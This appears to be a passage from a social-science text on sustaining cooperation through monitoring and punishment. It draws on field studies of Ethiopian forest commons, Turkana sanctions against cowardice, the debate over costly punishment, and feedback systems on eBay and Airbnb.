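In *Conditional Cooperation and Costly Monitoring Explain Success in Forest Commons Management*, Rustagi, Engel and Kosfeld (2010) studied 49 groups of Oromo herders who manage shared forests in the Bale Mountains of Ethiopia. They used an experiment to measure how many members were conditional cooperators, asked members about their monitoring, and compared the results with the state of each group's forest.

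Slightly more than a third of the participants were conditional cooperators, the most common type, but their share varied between groups. Groups with more of them had forests in better condition. Rustagi and colleagues identify monitoring as a key way conditional cooperators enforce cooperation. Monitoring is a second-order public good that some herders provide by spending time on patrol.

These results connect behaviour in an experiment with conditions in the field, which few studies of enforcement do. But the researchers could not assign conditional cooperators to groups at random, and living in a well-run group may make people more cooperative. The results also compare groups rather than individuals within them. A group can do well because many members patrol, even if each patroller does worse than a neighbour who stays at home, as happened with monitors in the Hamburg experiment.

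If people patrol only when others do, good intentions may also need some initial support from rules. In a later paper, *The interdependence of rules and cooperative values in commons management*, Rustagi found that groups had the best forests when they had both formal rules on use and cooperative values, and that neither was enough alone. The analysis tries to account for how the groups formed and for pre-existing differences, which gives firmer grounds for thinking the combination matters.

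### Cowardice on cattle raids

The Turkana of northern Kenya are a herding people of about a million, with no central authority to discipline them. They raid neighbouring peoples for cattle in groups of a few hundred warriors, each of whom has about a 1 per cent chance of being killed. A man who hangs back makes himself much safer and hardly changes the outcome of a raid that size.

In 2011 the anthropologists Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd published a study of how the Turkana deal with such men. *Study of East African group suggests punishment could sustain large-scale cooperation* (Yirka, 2011) reports that they interviewed 118 men, who described desertions in 43 per cent of raids and cowardice in 45 per cent. Punishment therefore does not prevent all free riding, and the community regularly has occasion to impose it. According to the study's *Supporting Information*, Mathew recruited nomadic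 herders when they visited a town, because the surrounding settlements were too dangerous. The figures depend on what these men remembered and were willing to tell.

Monitoring takes little effort because other warriors on the raid can see who hides. Members of the community judge the man together by discussing whether his conduct was an offence. His age-mates, a close group of men born within four to seven years of one another, then carry out the sanction. They may beat him or make him sacrifice an animal.

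Mathew (2017), in *How the second-order free rider problem is solved in a small-scale society*, examined what the Turkana think of a man who leaves it to others to act against a coward. In one story, a warrior named Etabo sees an age-mate behave like a coward and does nothing. In another, Losike reports the coward to his age-mates, and they beat him together. Seventy adults judged both men, saying, for instance, whether each had done right, whether anything should be done to him, and whether they would help him on the road or let him marry their daughter.

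Participants disapproved of Etabo far more than of Losike. They disapproved even more of men who beat a coward too severely or had an innocent man beaten. They also condemned retaliation more when the punishment had been deserved. Players in laboratory games often fail to make these distinctions.

The manner of punishing also affected whether participants called the punishment of a coward wrong. The regression in the study's *Appendix* implies the following probabilities that a typical participant would do so.

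| Who beats the coward | Probability of calling it wrong |
|---|---|
| His age-mates together | 3% |
| Men from a different age group | 53% |
| One age-mate, without consulting the others | 89% |

The Turkana regard a lone volunteer who punishes at a loss to himself as a wrongdoer, although he is central to many models of peer punishment. Their rule also limits how far responsibility can spread. A coward's age-mates cannot leave the punishment to somebody else, because others have much less right to punish him.

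Each man appears to lose fairly little by punishing. Participants generally expected a coward to help a warrior who had spared him, so a warrior who punishes risks losing a future favour. But they did not clearly expect a coward to refuse help to a warrior who had beaten him. When the penalty is an animal, the age-mates also benefit directly from the sacrifice.

The consequences for men who take no part are less certain. Many participants said they would criticise such a man or withhold help from him, but Mathew heard of no case of anyone directly sanctioning one. Mathew suggests that clear cases may be rare or hard to detect, and that subtler consequences may be enough to make men take part, since joining in a beating demands less than standing firm in a raid. The study establishes that the Turkana condemn second-order free riding, but not that this condemnation makes it unprofitable.

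*Institutionalised Commitment and Its Origins* (2026) discusses the Turkana in connection with partly institutionalised punishment, in which third parties may organise the sanction but bear few or none of its costs. This places the Turkana somewhere between peer punishment and a punishment fund.

### Guala's objection

Guala argues that people seldom punish free riders at substantial cost to themselves in everyday life. Laboratory experiments show that many people want to punish, but not that individual punishment sustains cooperation outside the laboratory. Participants in a typical experiment are anonymous, safe from retaliation and unable to express disapproval in any other way.

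The objection depends on two meanings of cost. The absolute cost is what a punisher gives up. The relative cost is how much worse the punisher does than group members who don't punish, and only this cost gives second-order free riders their advantage. If everyone punishes equally, the relative cost is zero even when the absolute cost is positive.

Guala finds both costs to be low in the ethnographic record. The anthropologist Polly Wiessner collected 171 episodes of punishment among the Ju/'hoansi of Botswana, most of them purely verbal. About 8 per cent had bad consequences for the punishers, such as damaged relationships, and none of these concerned sharing or economic free riding. Two per cent led to a physical confrontation, without serious injury. The Hadza of Tanzania often deal with a lazy or stingy member of the camp by moving away.

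Even material punishment can require little sacrifice from the punishers. Cephu, a Mbuti hunter in central Congo, secretly placed his net in front of the others' nets and caught the first animal. The group ridiculed him, told him he was free to leave, and took the meat from his family's huts. The punishers outnumbered him and gained food by punishing him.

Bowles, Boyd, Mathew and Richerson replied that the second-order problem exists whenever punishing costs a person more than that person gains from it, however small the difference. They also cited cases where the cost was extreme. Among the Aranda of central Australia, elders sometimes sent young men to execute an offender, and in two recorded cases the offender's relatives killed the executioners.

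The anthropologist Christopher Boehm described how foragers reduce that danger. Ethnographers had reported executions in 24 of the 50 foraging societies in his sample. In six of a smaller set of ten societies, the group asked a close male relative of the offender to kill him, because nobody would then take revenge. The executioner takes some risk and loses a kinsman, while the rest of the band benefits without contributing anything. Boehm argues that family ties determine who has to do the killing and who merely benefits, not a wish to avoid the burden. Selection can hardly favour second-order free riders over punishers if anyone might end up in either role.

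Another reply, from the economist Simon Gächter, is that effective punishment is rare because people behave well to avoid it. In a 50-period experiment with groups of three, players used 14.2 per cent of their opportunities to punish in the first half and 5.1 per cent in the second. Contributions in the second half averaged 17.6 tokens out of 20, compared with 6.4 in groups that could not punish. In the group with the median level of cooperation, nobody punished anyone after period 18. The argument applies only to the cost of punishing, since a community must keep watching the pasture even when nobody offends.

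Guala answered that the rarity of punishment is a weak defence, since both the presence and the absence of punishment would then count in favour of the theory. The objection is partly fair, but the two explanations make different predictions. If the threat of punishment keeps people honest, cooperation should fall where they learn that nobody will carry it out, whereas it should not fall if punishment is irrelevant. Ethnographers can seldom arrange such a test.

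The two sides are closer on the main point than their exchange suggests. Bowles and colleagues agree that the costlier forms of punishment are usually collective, and Guala accepts that a desire to punish may motivate people to create institutions. Guala noted that the version of the 2011 Turkana study available at the time did not analyze the costs of punishing. Mathew's later work measured expectations about future help, but still did not measure what punishers actually lost.

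### Ratings in online markets

A buyer who receives a parcel can see without extra effort whether the seller was honest, but telling other people takes effort. Suppose it takes 1 unit of effort to write a review that saves 200 later buyers an average of 0.02 units each. The review saves those buyers 4 units in total, but the reviewer gets none of that benefit.

In *The Market for Evaluations*, Avery, Resnick and Zeckhauser (1999) analysed product evaluations as a public good that people will undersupply. The problem is worse because everyone would rather wait for someone else to try an unknown product first. They proposed a central market in which later users pay early evaluators. They showed that such a market can have any two of the following properties but cannot guarantee all three: voluntary participation, the same prices for everyone, and payments in that cover payments out.

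Traders on eBay left far more feedback than purely self-interested traders would. Resnick and Zeckhauser (2002), in *Trust Among Strangers in Internet Transactions*, found that buyers rated sellers after about 52 per cent of sales and sellers rated buyers after about 61 per cent. More than 99 per cent of the buyers' ratings were positive.

Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2013), in *Engineering Trust*, attribute both the quantity of this feedback and its positive tone to reciprocity. About 70 per cent of the traders in their eBay data left feedback. Each side could see what the other had written before responding, so a positive rating often brought one in return, and a complaint invited retaliation. The prospect of a good rating gave people a private reason to contribute to a public record, but the risk of retaliation discouraged dissatisfied buyers from complaining, much as the threat of revenge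 discourages peer punishers.

In laboratory markets, Bolton and colleagues tested two ways to limit retaliation. One kept ratings hidden until both sides submitted theirs or the deadline passed. The other let buyers add a separate rating of the seller that the seller could not answer. Both made feedback more informative, which increased trust and made trade more efficient. eBay introduced detailed one-sided ratings of sellers in 2007, and in 2008 it stopped sellers from giving buyers negative ratings.

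*Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-Sided Reputation Systems* (Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz, 2021) reports a field experiment on the rental site Airbnb that tested whether people leave less feedback when hiding ratings weakens the exchange of favours. People wrote more reviews when they could not see the other side's review until they had submitted their own, perhaps because they were curious to read it. Retaliation declined and ratings became slightly less favourable, but hiding reviews did not measurably help guests avoid bad hosts.

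A platform can also learn from people who don't report. Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets*, divided each eBay seller's positive ratings by the seller's total transactions instead of by the number of ratings. The median seller's score fell from 100 per cent to 67 per cent, and the new measure distinguished much better between sellers. When eBay showed sellers with higher scores more prominently in search results, buyers were more likely to return. Missing ratings are informative because unhappy buyers are especially likely not to leave one, and the platform can count these missing ratings without asking buyers to do anything.

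eBay had a reason to do this work because it earns money when people trade. Like the Trentino guard, a platform gets a private return from monitoring, though its income grows with successful trade and not with the number of offences.

Paying reviewers directly has been less successful. *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?* (Fradkin and Holtz, 2023) reports an experiment in which Airbnb offered a coupon to guests who had not yet reviewed their stay. The offer produced more reviews, which were more critical on average, but did not improve the quality of later transactions. A shortage of reports may therefore do limited harm when many buyers deal with the same seller and the platform keeps the reports it receives.
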